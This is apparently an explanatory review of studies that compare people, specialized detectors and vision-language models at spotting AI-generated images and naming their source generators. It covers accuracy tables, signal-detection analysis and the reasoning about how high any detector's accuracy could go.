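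With 650 images, the margin of error is only about 4 percentage points either way, but it applies to one person's score, so the result can't show how much people differ or what a typical person would score. The researcher probably knew more about these generators than most people do, but the paper mentions no practice comparable to the 3,200 labeled images per source that the software learned from. The researcher also knew the purpose of the study, and a low human score strengthened the case for using software. The researcher did much better than guessing, but one person's score is too little evidence for a human baseline.

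### A group test with two sources

No published study seems to have asked people to choose among a dozen or so sources. The closest, *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models*, tested 130 people with two possible sources at a time. The images came from the four open-source generators that ranked highest on a public leaderboard in June 2026: Qwen-Image-2512, FLUX.2-dev, HiDream-O1-Dev and HunyuanImage-3.0.

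Each participant saw nine example images from one generator, labeled Set A, and nine from another, labeled Set B. Both sets used the same prompts. The examples stayed on the screen while the participant looked at ten new images, one at a time, and chose which set each was more likely to come from. Participants never learned whether their answers were right. They didn't have to know anything about the generators, so the test measured whether they could see a difference between the two sets.

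The 69 people who received no further help were right 62.61% of the time. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, averaged 99.99% on the same pairs of generators. Another 61 people saw one extra sentence with every question, advising them to compare style, texture and background. They scored 71.64%, 9 points higher than the first group (95% interval: 4.8 to 13.3 points). The hint helped with five of the six pairs of generators, but not with the pair HunyuanImage and Qwen-Image. Since the first group received no advice, some of the difference may have come from being reminded to look carefully rather than from the specific advice.

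Individual scores varied widely, but each person answered only ten questions, so some of that spread is luck. All the test images came from the same ten prompts, and prompts about other subjects might have given a different average.

The classifier outperformed people partly because it was trained on 3,200 images per generator, while they had nine. When the researchers trained it on ten images per generator, its accuracy fell to 60.96%, apparently on the version of the task with all four generators.

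| Judge | Possible answers | Accuracy | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft quiz players, real or AI | 2 | 62% | 0.24 |
| 69 people, no hint | 2 | 62.61% | 0.25 |
| 61 people, with hint | 2 | 71.64% | 0.43 |
| ResNet-50, ten training images per generator | 4 | 60.96% | 0.48 |
| One experienced researcher | 13 | 37.23% | 0.32 |
| Best software of Xu and colleagues | 13 | 90.96% | 0.90 |

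(The corrected scores are calculations from the published figures.)

When the classifier had about as many examples as people did, its corrected score was only slightly higher than that of the people with the hint. The comparison is rough because the number of answers differs, but it suggests that much of the software's lead comes from its ability to learn from thousands of labeled images, which few people would have the patience to study.

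Some studies, including *Interpretation of AI-Generated vs. Human-Made Images*, use the term "source identification" for the simpler task of telling AI images from human-made ones. In that study, the AI images came from Midjourney, DALL-E 3 and Firefly, but participants could only answer "made with AI" or "made without AI". The 71 participants who worked or had trained in visual fields recognized 82.6% of the human-made images, compared with 74.9% for the other 90 participants. On AI images the two groups were nearly equal, at 62.1% and 60.3%. The study did not test whether the professionals could tell the three generators apart.

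### Why sibling versions look alike

Two versions of one generator often share much of their design and training data, so the features people can describe, such as a cinematic style, tend to be the same in both. A person who has learned to recognize Midjourney may have no cues for telling version 5.2 from version 6.

Xu and colleagues' software had trouble with the same kind of choice. It often confused Midjourney 5.2 with 6, Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 2.0, and LCM images made in two steps with those made in four. The researchers also tested software on Stable Diffusion 1.1 to 1.5, which share a design but differ in training time. It named the right version only 30% of the time, when guessing would have given 20%.

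However, generators that share a name don't always produce similar images. The software confused DALL-E 3 with Midjourney more than with DALL-E 2, which builds its images differently. Designers of source tests should therefore report accuracy both for exact versions and for families of similar generators, and check the confusion table before deciding what counts as a family.

Software is better at telling sibling versions of a generator apart when it measures style in more detail than people can describe. Xu and colleagues recorded which visual features tend to occur together in each picture, but not where they appeared. Software trained on these records reached 92.80% accuracy, slightly more than software trained on the pictures themselves, and it confused sibling versions less often.

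In *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies*, a small neural network given only 38 measurements of texture, such as how the brightness of neighboring pixels varies together, was 99.76% accurate at identifying which of the four open-source generators made an image. ResNet-50 hardly needed the layout of the scene, still scoring 99.43% when it was trained and tested on pictures that the researchers had cut into small squares and shuffled.

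Texture measurements also worked when training images were scarce. With 157 images from each of four commercial generators, the small network was right on about 98% of new images, while ResNet-50, which had to learn from scratch which features to use, was right on about 70%.

Other clues are visible to people. Software named the generator 59.5% of the time from the outline of the main object alone, compared with 25% for guessing, and about 71% of the time from written descriptions of the background. Those descriptions often used "warm" for FLUX.2 backgrounds, "sunlit" for HunyuanImage, and "dark" and "green" for Qwen-Image. These are only tendencies, so a person has to see many pictures to notice them, and a single picture may not show them.

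### Damaged images and new subjects

Software got the scores above 90% on test images that closely resembled its training images. Mou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ImageAttributionBench*, tried thirteen methods on images from 31 generators, including GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Image. They trained the methods on undamaged images, then tested them on shrunken, compressed or blurred ones. In another test, they trained each method on a single subject (cats, human faces or bedrooms) and tested it on nine other subjects.

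| Test images | Average of 13 methods | Omni-DFA | DNA-Det | RepMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged, familiar subjects | 90.4% | 97.2% | 92.9% | 90.0% |
| Damaged, familiar subjects | 47.3% | 90.0% | 38.0% | 66.1% |
| Undamaged, new subjects | 45.6% | 39.8% | 71.3% | 64.3% |
| Damaged, new subjects | 24.2% | 31.5% | 27.3% | 49.4% |

Guessing would give about 3%, so even the lowest figure is well above chance. But no method did well in every row. Omni-DFA did well on damaged images but poorly on new subjects, and DNA-Det did the reverse. A method's accuracy on undamaged images is therefore a poor predictor of its accuracy on pictures from social media.

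These results seem to conflict with *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies*, in which ResNet-50 identified which of four generators made an image with 84.74% accuracy, even after the images were shrunk to two pixels by two. But that classifier had been trained on images damaged in the same way. Damage can leave plenty of information about the source, but in a form that software trained on clean images doesn't recognize. An investigator rarely knows exactly how a picture has been altered, so the lower figures are the better guide.

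Software makes errors on new subjects because it partly learns how each generator draws particular things. Mou and colleagues found that a classifier trained on cats did better on dogs and wild animals than on less similar subjects. Xu and colleagues saw a milder effect when they changed the type of prompt. Software trained on everyday scenes scored 89% on new everyday scenes but 69% on surreal ones.

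Editing an image can also make its source harder to identify. When Xu and colleagues used SDXL to repaint up to 15% of each test image, accuracy fell from 91% to 65%. Similar edits with Photoshop's Generative Fill lowered it only to 88%. SDXL was one of the twelve generators in the test, and the researchers suspect its edits made other generators' pictures look like SDXL's.

It is unclear whether people would lose more accuracy than software, or less, when images are damaged or edited, because nobody has repeated the test with such images. The one researcher's score of 37% came from undamaged images.

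### When the true source isn't on the list

A person or classifier choosing from a fixed list of sources has to name one of them, even if the image came from somewhere else. *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies* trained ResNet-50 on images from three of its four generators and tested it on images from the fourth. The classifier attributed 93% of HiDream's images to FLUX.2. The version trained on all four generators was also given real photographs, although "real" wasn't one of its possible answers, and it assigned FLUX.2 an average probability of 89%. A "none of these" option would help both people and software, but the test must then include images for which that is the right answer.

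A company may only need to know whether an image came from its own generator. In *Unknown Aware AI-Generated Content Attribution*, Thieu, Zhang and Bai (2026) trained software to separate DALL-E 3 images from everything else, using labeled images from only three other generators. Given a random DALL-E 3 image and a random image from one of those three generators, the software ranked the DALL-E 3 image as more likely to be from DALL-E 3 about 99% of the time. When the other image came from a generator not used in training, the rate was 93% for Midjourney, 93% for Firefly and 86% for SDXL.

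Thieu and colleagues raised these figures to between 90% and 94% with a mixed collection of unlabeled images. But that collection included images from Midjourney, Firefly and SDXL, so the higher figures don't measure how the software would handle a new generator. The researchers also cite OpenAI's reports that its DALL-E 3 classifier wrongly flagged about 5% to 10% of images from other AI models.

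Software can also fail when every source is on the list. In *Could AI Trace and Explain the Origins of AI-Generated Images and Text?*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained three standard classifiers to recognize five generators and real photographs, and their average F1 scores ranged from 0.84 to 0.97. The researchers then swapped faces in existing pictures using four different tools. The same types of classifier, retrained for this task, could often recognize the original pictures but scored only 0.21 to 0.26 on each tool, close to guessing. A swap changes only a small part of the picture, which leaves little evidence of the tool, though more specialized software might find some.

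For some decisions, how an image was processed matters more than which tool was used. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Real or Fake*, trained software to sort images into four groups: camera photographs, photographs restyled by AI, photographs with AI edits to their content, and fully generated images. On 3,200 test images, its average F1 score was 0.91, with the lowest score for camera photographs (0.84) and the highest for restyled photographs (0.96).

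The restyled images all came from one collection, so the software may have partly learned to recognize that collection. Li and colleagues acknowledge this kind of risk and say they had looked at the test images during earlier development. Their software was less accurate than several existing detectors on a collection they had kept out of training. They compared it with ten other methods but not with people, so there is no human baseline for this four-way choice.

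## Testing people and detectors on the same images

When a paper reports that a detector beats people, the two scores may come from different images, questions or scoring methods. A fair comparison keeps all three the same, which is harder to arrange than it sounds.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for comparing AI systems with people, recommends giving both the same instructions, worked examples, answer format and access to outside tools. In image tests, people and detectors should also judge the same images, or random samples from the same pool, with the same share of AI images and the same mix of generators.

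Differences in display size are easy to overlook. Software usually receives the full file, while people may see a shrunken copy on a phone. If a model gets labeled examples before the test, people should get the same ones. Both should have the same answer options, including "not sure" if the test allows it, and researchers should score both the same way.

Scoring can change whether people or detectors do better, even when both judge the same images. In the legal-evidence test by Tan and colleagues, 136 people and four vision-language models judged images from the same collection with the same answer options. But each person saw ten real and ten AI images, while each model judged all 200 real and 1,200 AI images in the collection.

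| Judge | All answers right | Balanced accuracy | Ranking score (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64.8% | 64.8% | 69% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.8% | 78.9% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60.4% | 76.9% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 | 41.9% | 66.1% | 75% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 42.1% | 66.2% | 61% |

People got a larger share of answers right than any model did, but every model had higher balanced accuracy, which gives real and AI images equal weight. The models never called a real photograph AI, but they missed many of the AI images, which made up six sevenths of their test. Balanced accuracy is therefore the fairer comparison here.

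The ranking score, known as AUC, is the chance that a judge rates a random AI image as more suspicious than a random real photograph. Guessing gives 50%. The score combines each answer with the stated confidence, so it indicates how well a judge might do with a different cut-off for calling an image AI-generated. Three of the four models scored higher than people.

### Why scores from different tests can't be subtracted

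Qwen3-VL-235B also took the portrait test run by Kim and colleagues, so its results can be compared with people's on two sets of images.

| Images | People | Qwen3-VL-235B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits | 85.2% | 87.1% | +1.9 points |
| Legal evidence | 64.8% | 66.2% | +1.4 points |

The model scored slightly higher than people on each set. Comparing the model's score on the portraits with people's score on the legal evidence would put the model 22 points ahead, while comparing its score on the legal evidence with people's score on the portraits would put it 19 points behind. Both gaps mainly reflect how much easier the portraits were.

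Even a fair comparison between people and a detector applies only to the images tested. In Pehlivanoglu and colleagues' study, a detector that Wang and colleagues released in 2020 scored 97% on faces from an older GAN, 48 points higher than people. When Tan and colleagues tried the same detector on their legal evidence, it detected only 1.2% of the AI images, so its balanced accuracy was about 50%, some 15 points below people's.

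The same detector can score much lower on different images. In *REALIS*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on images from 42 generators, including images that had been compressed, blurred or otherwise processed. A detector called RINE had an AUC of 97.3% on an older collection, GenImage, but 44.3% on the hardest processed images in the new collection. Comparing a human score with the 97.3% would not show whether people or RINE would do better on the newer images.

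Researchers also often report AUC for detectors but accuracy for people, which favors the detector. A person's accuracy depends on how readily they call an image fake, whereas a detector's AUC doesn't depend on its cut-off. Gushchin and colleagues tested a detector that had an AUC of about 92% on images from one generator but caught only 35% of those images at its standard cut-off of 0.5.

### Nineteen models and 198 portraits

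Kim and colleagues came close to a matched test by reusing the portraits from Kim and Kim's online experiment. The set had 70 real photographs and two AI versions of each, one from ChatGPT-4o and one from Imagen 3. Each model had written a description of the photograph and then generated a new portrait from that description. Kim and colleagues excluded all three versions of the four people shown in the practice round, which left 198 portraits.

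The researchers tested 19 vision-language models from nine companies. Each request contained the four labeled practice portraits that people had seen, followed by one new portrait to classify as real or AI. They weighted the models' scores to match the mix of images in people's sessions.

Some differences remained. The models received portraits 512 pixels wide, while people saw them at no more than 450, or 350 on narrow screens, and couldn't zoom in. The models also got the labeled examples again with every portrait, whereas people had to remember them. Both differences probably favored the models. Only the models had to give a confidence rating and a one-sentence reason for each portrait.

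In June 2026, the best of the first 14 models did about as well as adults in their 20s and 30s, who had scored 88.5% and 87.7%. GPT-5.5 and Qwen3-VL-235B both scored 87.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 86.7%. About four weeks later, the researchers tested five newly released models. One of them, gpt-5.6-sol, scored 92.8% (95% interval: 89.8% to 95.8%), clearly above the average for people in their 20s. At maximum reasoning effort, it scored 94.3% and made no false alarms.

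Another July model, claude-fable-5, identified all 132 AI portraits but also labeled 22.7% of the real photographs as AI. This gave it a score of 88.6%, the same as that of young adults.

| Judge | Balanced accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults in their 20s | 88.5% | 2.33 | about 0 |
| Adults in their 60s | 65.9% | 0.87 | about 0 |
| gpt-5.6-sol | 92.8% | 3.13 | +0.44 |
| claude-fable-5 | 88.6% | 3.41 | −0.97 |
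| GPT-5.5 | 87.1% | 2.42 | +0.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 64.0% | 1.27 | −1.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.3% | 1.11 | +1.45 |

(GPT-5.5's c and the d' of the last two models are calculations from the published rates.)

The models differed widely in how readily they called an image AI. Claude Opus 4.8 called 68% of the real photographs AI, while Llama 4 Maverick accepted almost all of them as real but caught only 18% of the AI portraits. More expensive models didn't always score higher. Opus scored about 23 points below Sonnet, a cheaper model from the same company.

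Kim and colleagues conclude that models lack people's balance between suspicion and trust. But the human c is an average over many people, while each model is a single judge. A group with equal numbers of suspicious and trusting people would also average about zero. The comparison shows that some models lean heavily one way, but it doesn't rule out that individual people do too.

A model that beats the average young adult can also still lose to some young adults. Scores among people in their 20s had a standard deviation of 10 points. Roughly half of that variance is luck, since the test had only 20 portraits, so real differences in ability have a standard deviation of about 7 points. On that rough estimate, a quarter or more of people in their 20s would match gpt-5.6-sol's 92.8% in a longer test.

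Models can't easily simulate the effect of age. When the researchers asked four models to answer as a typical person in their 20s or 60s, the models' scores barely changed, and GPT-5.5 even did slightly better as the older person. A role-playing model is therefore no substitute for a human baseline.

### When the example portraits change

Kim and colleagues repeated the test five times with different labeled practice portraits to see how much these mattered. On average, a model changed its answer at least once on 25.7% of the test portraits. The share ranged from 11.4% for claude-fable-5 to 36.7% for gpt-5.6-terra.

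Scores also varied with the set of examples. The two July leaders, gpt-5.6-sol and claude-fable-5, averaged 92.1% and 91.9% over the five repeats, so their lead over the young adults' average didn't depend on one favorable set. But gpt-5.6-sol fell to 84.5% with one set, and GPT-5.5 ranged from 72.3% to 89.0%, so a single run could have placed GPT-5.5 well below or slightly above the young adults' average.

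When the researchers reran the original request unchanged, GPT-5.5 gave a different answer on 9.1% of the portraits, only slightly below the 11.4% average with new examples. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 1.5% and 6.8%, so most of its changes came from the examples.

The 25.7% can't be compared with a human figure. Each person judged a portrait only once, so nobody knows how often people would change their answers on a second viewing or after different practice portraits. The results show that models are inconsistent, but not that people are more consistent.

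### What a poor cut-off costs

Claude-fable-5 has the highest d' in the table, 3.41, but its accuracy only equals that of young adults. Signal detection theory can estimate how much accuracy the model lost through its bias toward answering "AI".

1. The model caught 132 of 132 AI portraits. After the usual correction for perfect scores, the hit rate is 132.5/133, or 99.6%, and z(99.6%) is about 2.673.
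2. It called 15 of 66 real photographs AI. The corrected false-alarm rate is 15.5/67, or 23.1%, and z(23.1%) is about −0.734.
3. The difference between the two gives a d' of 3.41, and c is −(2.673 − 0.734)/2, or −0.97.
4. A neutral cut-off lies halfway between the two bell curves, half of d' from each center. The share of either curve on the correct side is then Φ(3.41/2), where Φ is the reverse of z. This is about 96%.

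With a neutral cut-off, the model should therefore get about 96% of both kinds right. It got 100% of the AI portraits and 77.3% of the real ones, an average of 88.6%. On this estimate, it lost about 7 points by answering "AI" too often. The same calculation for gpt-5.6-sol gives 94%, only about a point above its actual score, because it favored one answer less strongly.

The 96% is based on the assumption that the two bell curves are equally wide, and it depends heavily on the correction for a perfect hit rate. A model that misses 2% of AI portraits in the long run would have about a 7% chance of catching 132 in a row. With a 98% hit rate and the same false-alarm rate, d' would be about 2.8 and the neutral score about 92%.

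The published interval for d', 3.10 to 3.75, doesn't account for this possibility. The researchers calculated it by repeatedly resampling the portraits, and every resample also had a perfect hit rate.

The cut-off also depends on the examples. The 88.6% came from the run with the original practice portraits, where claude-fable-5 had its lowest score of the six runs. A user who wants fewer false alarms might therefore try other examples or treat the model's least confident "AI" answers as "real", then check the results on images with known answers.

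### Faces, then videos

Pehlivanoglu and colleagues compared people with specialized detectors twice and got opposite results. In the first experiment, 2,203 students each rated 200 faces on a scale from 1 (fake) to 10 (real). Half were photographs and half came from StyleGAN2, after the researchers had removed faces with visible flaws. In the second, 1,901 other students rated 70 ten-second videos, half of them deepfakes. The researchers tested two detectors on each set.

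| | Faces | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| Students, real items recognized | 67% | 75% |
| Students, fakes caught | 31% | 50% |
| Students, overall | 49% | 63% |
| Better detector, real items recognized | 97% | 14% |
| Better detector, fakes caught | 97% | 83% |
| Better detector, overall | 97% | 49% |
| Other detector, overall | 79% | 39% |

The video detector labelled most videos fake, including 83% of the deepfakes and 86% of the real ones, so moving its cut-off would hardly have helped. Students did better on the videos than other students had done on the faces, and their AUC was also higher (0.67 compared with 0.53).

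The researchers suggest that movement gives people extra clues that the software uses poorly. That may be part of the explanation, but the choice of detectors probably matters more. They picked face detectors that earlier work had found good at spotting GAN images. For the videos, they left out detectors trained on the collection the videos came from, to keep the test independent.

That is a reasonable way to test how well existing software handles unfamiliar videos, but it doesn't show how well software could do with suitable training. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues acknowledge this and cite detectors of the same general type that were 80% to 90% accurate on other videos.

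The type of fake also changed. StyleGAN2 had generated the entire face image, while the deepfake videos showed altered faces against real backgrounds. The weaker video detector analyzed whole frames, so most of its input was authentic. The rating scales and the students differed too, so movement alone may not explain the 14-point rise in human accuracy.

The experiments show that a detector can far outperform people on material it is suited to, but can do worse than people on unfamiliar material. They therefore don't support a general rule that machines are better at images and people at videos.

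### AI images as legal evidence

In the test by Tan and colleagues, the results also depended heavily on which generator made the images. Each figure below is the share of images that the judge called AI.

| Source of the images | People | Average of four vision-language models | Wang's detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 93.0% | 97.6% | 0% |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83.1% | 86.4% | 4.5% |
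| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 62.4% | 40.3% | 0.5% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 52.5% | 14.8% | 2.0% |
| Flux-2-Max | 51.0% | 19.8% | 0% |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 48.5% | 5.9% | 0% |
| Real photographs | 35.8% | 0% | at most 2.5% |

The best of the three specialized detectors caught only 9.2% of the AI images, and one caught none. All three were older or publicly available tools that the researchers used with a standard cut-off, so these results are weak evidence of how well newer detectors could do.

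People flagged 48.5% of Gemini-3-Pro-Image pictures as AI, about eight times the models' rate, but they also flagged 35.8% of real photographs. Balanced accuracy on that generator works out to about 56% for people and 53% for the models. Guessing would produce similar flag rates for real and generated images, so the gap between people's two rates suggests some ability to tell them apart, although Tan and colleagues describe the 48.5% as indistinguishable from chance.

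All four models missed the same 38.8% of the AI images. If their errors were independent, this figure would have been about 10%. The researchers conclude that combining several models adds little. However, much of the overlap arises because some generators' images are harder to detect than others'. If the models' errors were independent within each generator, all four would still miss about 29% of the images. The remaining gap suggests that the same individual images are also difficult for the different models.

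People's errors seemed to differ more from the models' errors than the models' errors did from one another. Whether people were right about an image correlated only weakly with whether a given model was right (0.26 to 0.34), compared with 0.66 to 0.84 between models. But each image had fewer than three clear human verdicts on average, so chance had a large effect on the human results and would have weakened their correlation with the models' results.

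On 18.8% of the images, most people were right and most models were wrong. The reverse was true on 10.4%, and both majorities were wrong on 15.2%. Most of the images were AI-generated, which favors judges who are more inclined to call an image fake. With an even mix of real and AI images, the models would be right more often where people were wrong, because the models never called a real photograph fake.

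### What people and machines rely on

People in this test sometimes used everyday knowledge that didn't appear in the models' explanations. One person judged a picture of burnt toast served with fresh tomatoes to be fake because nobody would plate burnt food that way. All four models labelled it real with high confidence. General features such as natural textures, or the absence of AI artifacts, made up 96% of GPT-5.1's reasons for answering "real" but only 14% of people's.

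But attention to detail can also mislead people. They rejected about half of the real receipts, often because of creases, warped paper or uneven text, which are all normal.

Kim and colleagues collected 3,738 reasons from their models and sorted them by visual cue. The most common cues were overly smooth surfaces (49%), skin texture (45%) and a too-perfect appearance (45%). People had ticked similar items on a checklist after the test. Excluding 202 responses with a form error, 64% of people chose a painting-like look, 61% texture and 35% eyes, which appeared in only 10% of the models' reasons. The percentages for people and models aren't directly comparable because people filled in one checklist for 20 portraits.

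Citing a cue doesn't prove that it helped. When models described a portrait as too smooth, they were 24 points more accurate than usual on AI portraits but 78 points less accurate on real ones. This would be expected if a model describes a portrait as "too smooth" whenever it labels it "AI". In that case, the explanation mostly repeats the verdict and isn't separate evidence for it.

Some explanations were a little more informative. "AI" answers that mentioned smoothness were right about 12 percentage points more often than those that didn't. For people, texture was the only visual cue on the checklist associated with higher accuracy, with a difference of 3.8 percentage points after adjusting for age, sex and device. People who relied on eyes or abnormal text did slightly worse.

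The researchers contrast a cue that was useful to people with the models' tendency to justify their answers. This contrast is weaker than it looks because they compared different participants in the human test but different answers in the model test.

Researchers can also compare cues by their location in the picture. For *AI-Generated Images*, 100 people marked one or two suspicious points in each of 52 AI pictures and explained their choices. When they marked a person, they mostly chose the face or hands. The researchers then used 16 methods to map the areas that had influenced four detectors. They compared these maps with a map of people's marks using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two maps emphasize the same areas equally and 0 when they don't overlap.

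The best match averaged 0.47 for all marks about visual quality and 0.46 for all those about the realism of the content. It was usually lower for single types of flaw, such as 0.38 for texture, 0.29 for perspective and lighting, and 0.22 for nonsense text. The researchers picked the best combination of method and detector, so typical agreement must have been lower. Agreement was highest for pictures without people, probably because faces and hands draw people's attention in the others.

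All 52 pictures were AI-generated, and participants were told to find traces of AI. Their marks therefore show what looked suspicious, but not whether they would have found similar faults in real photographs.

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Perceptual Artifacts*, had annotators outline every visible flaw they could find in about 3,000 AI images. The researchers compared these outlines with the areas that seemed to drive the verdicts of seven existing detectors. The overlap (IoU) was 9% or less for all seven. One detector, CoDE, reached 76.5% balanced accuracy with an overlap of only 2.9%. The detectors were also not consistently better on images with visible flaws than on images without any.

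Maps of a detector's attention are only approximate, but these results suggest that specialized detectors can be right for reasons people can't see. Vision-language models may have more in common with people. People caught 80.4% of ChatGPT-4o's portraits and 88.9% of Imagen 3's, and 15 of the 19 models tested by Kim and colleagues also did worse on ChatGPT-4o's. People and models could still be using different cues, because a portrait with fewer faults of every kind would be harder for both.

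### How far the portrait results reach

The July 2026 models overtook the average young adult on a narrow task. Every picture was a portrait. Half were real, and the rest were made with the versions of two generators available in July 2025. Images from newer generators may be harder for people, models or both to judge. *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports that existing detectors do worse on images from GPT Image2 and Nano Banana2.

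In *Fleet* (2026), a detector called SAFE caught 100% of images from ProGAN, an early GAN, but only 0.1% of those from Nano Banana Pro. These figures are for specialized detectors, so they don't predict how gpt-5.6-sol would do, but they are a good reason to test it again on new images.

Some of the portraits may also have been in the models' training data. The real photographs belong to a public collection that AI companies could have used for training. The AI versions have been online since August 2025, and the public files from Kim and Kim's experiment show which portraits are real. Claude-fable-5 labeled 15 of the 66 real photographs as AI, so it can't have memorized all the answers, but familiarity with some of the portraits could still have helped it or the other models.

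Such contamination would weaken Kim and colleagues' main conclusion, because part of the models' lead over people might then come from memorization. Kim and colleagues write that it would strengthen the conclusion by raising the models' scores. To rule out contamination, researchers would need to take new photographs, make AI versions of them, and test both people and models before publishing any of the pictures.

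## What a low human score says about the best possible detector

On the portraits that Kim and colleagues used, adults in their 60s were right 65.9% of the time and the best model was right 92.8% of the time. Both judged pictures from the same pool, so both had the same ceiling, meaning the highest accuracy any detector could reach from the image alone. A researcher who tested only the oldest group could have taken their score as a sign that the ceiling was low. The limit claim rests on that kind of inference, often from human scores well below 66%.

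### The argument in steps

At its most persuasive, the argument runs as follows:

1. A detector that receives only an image can use only differences between real and AI images that are present in the image.
2. People are very good at finding differences between images. They recognize faces, objects and materials almost without error, and they have a lifetime's experience of how the world looks.
3. Developers train generators to imitate photographs in every respect, so as the visible differences disappear, the invisible ones should shrink too.
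4. On images from good generators, attentive people do only a little better than guessing.
5. Real and AI images therefore differ very little, and even the best possible detector could do only a little better than people.

The first premise is true by definition, and the fourth is true of some collections, such as Pavão's, where people scored 54%. The conclusion depends on the second and third, which connect what people notice with what is in the image.

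### Human error as an estimate of the lowest possible error

The second premise resembles a common habit in machine learning. To judge how much they can still improve a system, developers often use the human error rate as an estimate of the Bayes error rate, the lowest error rate that any system could reach.

*Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2018), a guide for people who build machine learning systems, gives the usual account. In one example, 14% of recordings are so noisy that even a person can't tell what the speaker said, so the best possible speech recognition system might also get about 14% wrong. A system that gets 15% of its training recordings wrong then has almost no room to improve on them, but it could improve a lot if the lowest possible error were close to zero.

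Ng recommends this estimate for tasks that people do reasonably well, such as recognizing pictures or transcribing speech. A lesson in Ng's online course, *understanding human level performance*, includes the same condition. For tasks that people do badly, such as recommending books or predicting the stock market, Ng writes that it's hard to know the lowest possible error.

Human error also gives only an upper limit on the lowest possible error. In Ng's medical example, people with basic training misread 15% of X-rays, junior doctors 10%, experienced doctors 5%, and a team of doctors who discuss each image 2%. Ng uses the 2% because the team has shown that it is achievable, but notes that the lowest possible error could be lower. In another example, people get 10% of noisy recordings wrong and a system gets 8% wrong, so human error is not the minimum.

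Using human error as an estimate of the lowest possible error does little harm when people do well. If the best people have a 2% error rate, the lowest possible error is between 0% and 2%, so the estimate is at most two points too high. If people have a 38% error rate on a real-or-AI test, the lowest possible error could be anywhere from 0% to 38%.

Human error can also be a good estimate of the lowest possible error when people's labels define the correct answers. Ng's letter *AI Versus Human-Level Performance, Part 2* gives the example of people checking photographs of phones for scratches. Suppose that a fifth of the phones have borderline scratches and that two labelers guess about those. They will disagree on about 10% of all the phones, so each scores about 90% against the other's labels. Software can't predict their guesses, so it can't beat 90% either. In such cases, Ng advises agreeing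 on what counts as a scratch.

The letter contrasts this with X-rays, where the person who labels an image may also have a biopsy result. A real-or-AI test is more like the X-ray case, so disagreement between viewers doesn't limit how well software can do.

### The ceiling as a number

The ceiling depends on how much the real images and the AI images differ statistically. Total variation distance (TV) measures this difference on a scale from 0%, when the two collections are statistically identical, to 100%, when they don't overlap at all. With equal numbers of real and AI images, Nebioglu and colleagues give the relation as

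best accuracy = 1/2 + TV/2

In this example with invented figures, a detector measures only the amount of fine noise in each image and sorts the images into four levels.

| Noise level | Real photographs | AI images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 10% | 40% | 30 points |
| Low | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| High | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| Very high | 40% | 10% | 30 points |

TV is half the sum of the differences, or (30 + 10 + 10 + 30)/2 = 40%. The formula then gives a best accuracy of 50% + 40%/2 = 70%. A detector reaches this by answering "AI" at the two lower levels, where AI images are more common, and "real" at the two higher ones, where real images are. It labels 70% of the AI images and 70% of the real images correctly.

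Now suppose a viewer can't tell the two middle levels apart. Together, these levels contain half of the real photographs and half of the AI images, so they don't help this viewer tell real from AI. For this viewer, TV is (30 + 0 + 30)/2 = 30%, and the best possible score is 65%. A viewer who can't see the noise at all scores 50%. The detector can still reach 70% on the same images.

Overlooking or merging differences between images can lower TV but never raise it. The ceiling depends on the TV computed from complete images. Nobody can calculate that TV directly, because there are far too many possible images to count how often each one occurs.

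The ceiling applies to new images from the same sources. Software that had memorized the answers for a fixed set of 200 images would label them all correctly, whatever the ceiling was.

### A person is one possible detector

The formula covers every method of judging an image, including asking a person. If people are right 62% of the time on an even mix, the ceiling is at least 62% and TV is at least 24%. The ceiling could still be as high as 100%.

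The same reasoning works with a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026), which is about text, notes that the gap between the two can't exceed TV for any detector. Pavão's participants had a hit rate of 52% and a false-alarm rate of 44%, so TV for those pictures was at least 8% and the ceiling at least 54%. On the portraits, the best model's 92.8% puts the ceiling at about 93% or higher, allowing for some luck in the sample. Even a score below chance is informative, because if someone is right only 42% of the time on an even mix, software could reverse every answer and be right 58% of the time.

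An invisible watermark could put the ceiling far above the human score. Suppose a generator adds a pattern to every image that software can read but people can't see. People would score exactly as before, but the ceiling would rise to nearly 100%. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) point out in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* that a watermark can also bring TV close to its maximum for text. Generators can also leave distinctive marks unintentionally, which would explain how software identified the correct source out of thirteen 91% of the time, while an experienced researcher managed 37%.

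People also know things about the world that a detector may not. One participant in the test by Tan and colleagues, for example, was suspicious of burnt toast served with fresh tomatoes. Knowing which scenes are plausible is part of knowing how real photographs differ from AI images. The best possible detector would use that difference too, so it would still score at least as high as people do.

A particular detector can still score lower than people do. Software that measures only noise has a lower maximum score than the best possible detector, and might never match a person who notices the toast.

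Participants who read a caption, look up where a picture came from, or compare a photograph with an AI version of it can score higher than any detector could from a single image. A human score is therefore a safe minimum for the best possible detector's score only if participants had no information beyond the image itself.

### Whether human difficulty is still a clue

Even so, a low human score may make it more likely that the best possible detector would also score low. Fifteen of the 19 models that Kim and colleagues tested did worse on images from the generator that people found harder, and both people and commercial detectors scored around 55% on some AI edits. If people and detectors struggle with the same images despite working so differently, those images may contain few signs of AI generation or editing.

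The first result compares how hard the two generators are, so it doesn't show how high a score is possible on either. Claude-fable-5 caught every portrait from both generators, although it also labeled many real photographs as AI. Gpt-5.6-sol did worse on ChatGPT-4o's portraits, catching 80.3% of them, almost the same share as people (80.4%). But people labeled about 14% of the real photographs as AI, while the model did so for only about 1.5%, so even on the harder generator it was clearly better at telling AI portraits from real photographs.

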